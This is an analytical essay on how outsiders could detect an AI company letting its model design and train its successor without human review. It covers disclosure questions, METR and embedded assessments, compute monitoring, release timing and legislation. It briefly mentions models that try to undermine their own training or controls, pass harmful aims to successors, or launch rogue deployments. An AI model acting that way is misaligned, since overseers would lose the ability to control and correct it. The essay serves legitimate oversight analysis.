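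A company can cross the red line on self-improvement without touching anyone else's computers, which makes a crossing hard to detect from outside. Suppose the Californian company from the previous section requires a person to approve every change to the way it trains new models. On 1 March 2027, four weeks after employees began using the unreleased model, managers drop this requirement to save time. The model chooses the design of its successor, writes the code and starts the training run, and nobody checks its decisions. The successor is ready on 26 April, and the company uses it internally without announcing it. This crosses the red line unless a manager's general decision to use AI counts as "explicit human approval", which is the most lenient reading of that phrase.

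### A standard set of questions

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about the models that do their most sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data and testing other models. These models include ones that developers also sell, since those can do the same work. The questions fall into four categories.

| Category | Examples of questions | Risks of answering |
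|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in fields such as hacking? What share of internal computing do they use? | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks do the models perform? For how long do they work without human direction? | Competitors learn the company's methods, and heavy automation attracts scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor its models? Has it tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn where the safeguards are weak |
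| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? | Poor practices embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining itself closely |

The paper prioritises four questions that should be useful without burdening companies much: how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures apply, which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last question is almost a direct test of the red line on self-improvement. In the hypothetical case, an honest company would report that its experts had reviewed every change before 1 March and none since.

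The percentage of changes that people review can still be misleading. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in three months, and 20 of them determine how the new model works. If people review the other 980 and leave those 20 to the AI, the company can truthfully report a review rate of 98%. It would be better to ask companies separately about the most important decisions, such as which design to use and whether to start a large training run.

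Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models. If the company last reported on 1 February, its next report would be due on 2 May, six days after the successor was ready. Dropping human review is obviously a significant change and should trigger an earlier report, but the company would decide whether it counts as one. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies might have to report very often under this rule, and might rush their reports.

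The paper also acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models. It still argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This is plausible for a company whose practices are just untidy, but one that has crossed a red line has a much stronger incentive to mislead, because answering honestly would mean admitting it.

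### METR's pilot assessment

Outsiders have already checked some of what companies say about their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company as a whole, without waiting for a product launch. It judged that if the companies' AI agents had started a small rogue deployment, a serious effort to shut it down would have succeeded.

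METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the final public report, although all four received a draft a week before publication. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve some evaluation reports.

The companies still had considerable control. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its information. METR wanted to preserve good relations, so it was reluctant to contest redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its assessment.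 It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The hypothetical company could use the right to withdraw silently. If METR discovered in March that nobody was approving changes to the training process, the company could leave before the report came out, and the public would read only about its competitors. This would be harder for the four companies that took part in the pilot, because the public now knows who they are and would ask questions if one were missing from the next report. A company that had never taken part would not face this pressure.

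Timing would also be a problem. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its findings on 19 May. If an assessment followed the same dates in 2027, it would cover the decision of 1 March, and the public could read about it 79 days after it was made. If managers waited until 17 March to make the decision, METR would have no occasion to discover it until its next assessment. METR had only tentative plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

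### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Such an assessor could notice a crossed red line without waiting for the next assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to have embedded assessors. Outsiders used to test mainly finished models shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use.

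In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company equipment and desks in its offices, and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

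METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is an example of such access in practice. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was also able to disagree publicly with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, a question close to the red line on self-improvement.

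OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their work includes internal deployment, and they are allowed to explain publicly how it was limited. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

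OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

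In the hypothetical case, an assessor with general access could see from the record of changes to the training process that approvals stopped on 1 March, and could question this within days. Assessors looking for models that undermine the controls on them might notice nothing wrong, because this model was doing what managers wanted. A review of the company's deception tests would be even less likely to uncover the decision.

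Publication could still be difficult. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in November, so it could probably have warned the public that risk at such a company had risen sharply. But the end of human review would not be public information, and the company might call it commercially sensitive. The public could then learn that something serious had happened without learning which red line the company had crossed.

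Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. The essay appeared a month before the October arrangement, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can be independent. The objection about authority remains strong. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot revoke its examiners' access.

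### Monitoring computing power

Outsiders can observe some of a company's computing without the access to people and records that assessors need. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes computing power as promising to check because training a leading model takes a lot of it, large data centres are easy to find, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Many properties of a model itself are hard to verify, even for its developer.

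Under one plan in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would check for the notification before granting access. If an international body received the notifications, several governments could learn of a run at the same time, as they do when the nuclear sensor network detects an explosion.

A rough calculation shows how conspicuous the successor's training run would be. Suppose it takes 2 × 10^26 operations and each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. The run then needs 2 × 10^11 seconds of work from a single chip. Eight weeks contain about 4.8 million seconds, so the company needs

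2 × 10^11 ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 41,000 chips.

A provider would almost certainly notice a customer renting 41,000 chips for eight weeks. But the notification would reveal only that the company was training a large model. Even a truthful form would look the same whether people had designed the successor or the model had designed it alone.

Monitoring is more useful for enforcing a rule about training runs themselves, such as the registration requirement that the Beijing signatories wanted. A developer that failed to register a run would break the rule, and the provider's records would prove it. Even this rule would miss progress that needs little computing power, such as a better training method that the model discovers through many small experiments. A high threshold could also miss some very capable models, as California's already does.

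Developers can also avoid the checks by renting chips in a country that does not require them. A company with its own data centre has no provider that could be asked for a notification. The brief describes tamper-detecting power meters and devices that record how much data passes between chips. Inspectors could add both to existing data centres to see when the chips were busy, but neither could show what the chips were calculating.

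Future chips might confirm more about a training run without revealing a company's secrets. Experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on them. Estimates of what it would take to develop such chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never being possible. A chip could perhaps block a large run from starting without an employee's digital signature. But an employee can sign without understanding what the model has designed, so a signature would only partly settle whether a human approved it.

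### Would releasing models sooner help?

None of these methods requires public access to the model. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that safety efforts focus too much on release. By then, a company may already have used the model to build a more capable one. If the first model has harmful aims, it can pass them to its successor before anyone outside the company examines either model.

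Delaying release but not internal use therefore widens the gap between internal and public models and does not reduce this danger. It also gives society less time to understand the strongest models and concentrates their power in fewer hands. The essay tentatively recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors release before companies use them in that research. Releasing a model only to a few partners would lose most of the benefits of public release.

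Some safety laws could widen the gap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a published report only when a company releases a model, which gives companies another reason to use one privately before releasing it. The essay suggests, with little confidence, that such rules may do more harm than good.

The most serious objection is that criminals can use a public model for cyberattacks or to help design biological weapons. The essay concedes that delaying the first models with a real chance of causing a catastrophe would probably reduce risk in the short term, but calls the effect over one to five years unclear, because a release also helps defenders and reveals dangers while they are still manageable. A company could instead give defenders a permanent head start, much as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. But this would be expensive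 and require discipline, and a sudden jump in the public models could later catch people unprepared.

Another objection is that competitors could copy a released model or use it in their own research, which would speed up AI development overall. The essay's guess is that the benefits of early release are larger. The essay suggests blocking the use of public models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

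Such a block would largely prevent a release from revealing whether a red line on self-improvement had been crossed. If the public version refuses to do AI research, independent testers cannot find out whether the full version could build its successor. Companies could solve this by giving selected testers an unrestricted version, but outsiders would again depend on private access.

Suppose nevertheless that the hypothetical company had to release its model without such a block on 1 February, before employees could use it for research. Testers would have had four weeks to discover that it could do most of the work of building a successor, and could have warned regulators. They still would not have learned about the decision the managers made on 1 March. Early release lets testers find out what a model can do, so it would help most under the strict reading of the Beijing line, which prohibits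 the ability itself.

### Amodei's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei set out measures affecting both release and internal use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic was pausing general releases and putting off pretraining its next model, and had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

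| Measure | What it delays | Effect on the internal–public gap | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release | Public access | Widens it while internal models improve | Yes, because a launch would end the pause |
| Limits on one internal model | Most employees' use of it | Limits what the company gains from the gap | No |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The next model | Slows its growth | Not directly |
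| 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research | Slows its growth slightly | No, but an embedded assessor could check the dates |

The pause on release is the kind of measure the AI Futures Project warns about, but the other measures address the project's main complaint by also slowing internal work. The project's forecasters expect the pretraining delay to have little effect on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei could both be right, since a delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over competitors without making dangerous capabilities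 arrive much later.

Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that the delay is real. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage of development, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. These moves make the pause look less like a routine step under a new name, but they do not establish when a particular training run would have started.

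Amodei's proposed legislation deals more directly with red lines. He describes AI-assisted AI research as a spectrum, from writing routine code to a model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He suggests drawing a line between these extremes by having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

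A waiting period would make a violation depend on dates rather than on human approval. If the hypothetical company's model had been ready on 1 February, a 60-day rule would have barred anyone from using it to improve other models until 2 April, and a 90-day rule until 2 May. Using it to design a successor on 1 March would have broken either rule, even if people had approved each step. An inspector could establish this from computer records without judging how well anybody understood the design. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended on 15 February, so it would not have prevented the crossing.

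Lifland's group estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The group generously assumes that every small improvement triggers a new wait. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide a large improvement into several small ones and use each immediately. Anthropic's Model 2, about 1.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5, would be hard to classify.

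### If the developer refuses

Several of these methods depend on the company being examined, because no law yet requires it to take part.

| Method | What it could reveal about the hypothetical crossing | Whose consent it needs now | Who learns the result | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | The end of human review, if the answers are honest | The developer's | The public in outline, regulators in detail | It fails |
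| Periodic assessment | The end of human review, if the timing is right | The developer's | The assessor, then the public after redactions | It fails, though people may notice a missing company |
| Embedded assessors | The end of human review, possibly within days | The developer's | The assessors, then the public after redactions | It fails once the company ends their access |
| Checks by chip providers | The training run, but not who designed it | The provider's, unless a law requires the checks | A government or international body | It works if the company rents its chips |
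| Earlier release | The model's ability to build a successor | The developer's | Everyone | It fails |
| Reports by employees | The end of human review | One informed employee's | A regulator or the press | It works if somebody is willing to speak |

Employees are the only people on this list who could reveal everything about the crossing against the company's wishes. The engineers who used to approve changes would all know that they had stopped. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists legal protection for employees who speak out as one of its four main means of verification, along with audits, software records and hardware. But a regulator can't choose when somebody will speak, and a company can limit how many people know about a decision.

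Laws could require developers to give outside assessors access that would otherwise depend on the developers' consent. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at all frontier AI companies, mandatory testing, and risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block internal training and use if they presented an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these proposals, though he expects disputes about which risks are unacceptable. Under such a law, the company in the hypothetical case would have had to show assessors the record of changes to its training process.

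A regulator still has to know which companies to inspect, and chip providers could help. The regulator could use their records to identify a developer that had never launched a product, but not to tell whether it had crossed the line. Suppose the records gave the regulator a 90% chance of finding the hypothetical company, and inspectors then had a 50% chance of establishing that human review had stopped. The chance of discovery would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, so a penalty above about 22 would deter a company that stood to gain 10. With only a 5% chance of discovery through leaks, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

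The company might still refuse to let the inspectors in. A law could make this refusal an offence, as the EU already does when a company blocks a model evaluation. The regulator could then punish the company for the refusal, a clear act on a known date, even if nobody outside the company ever learned how it had built the successor.
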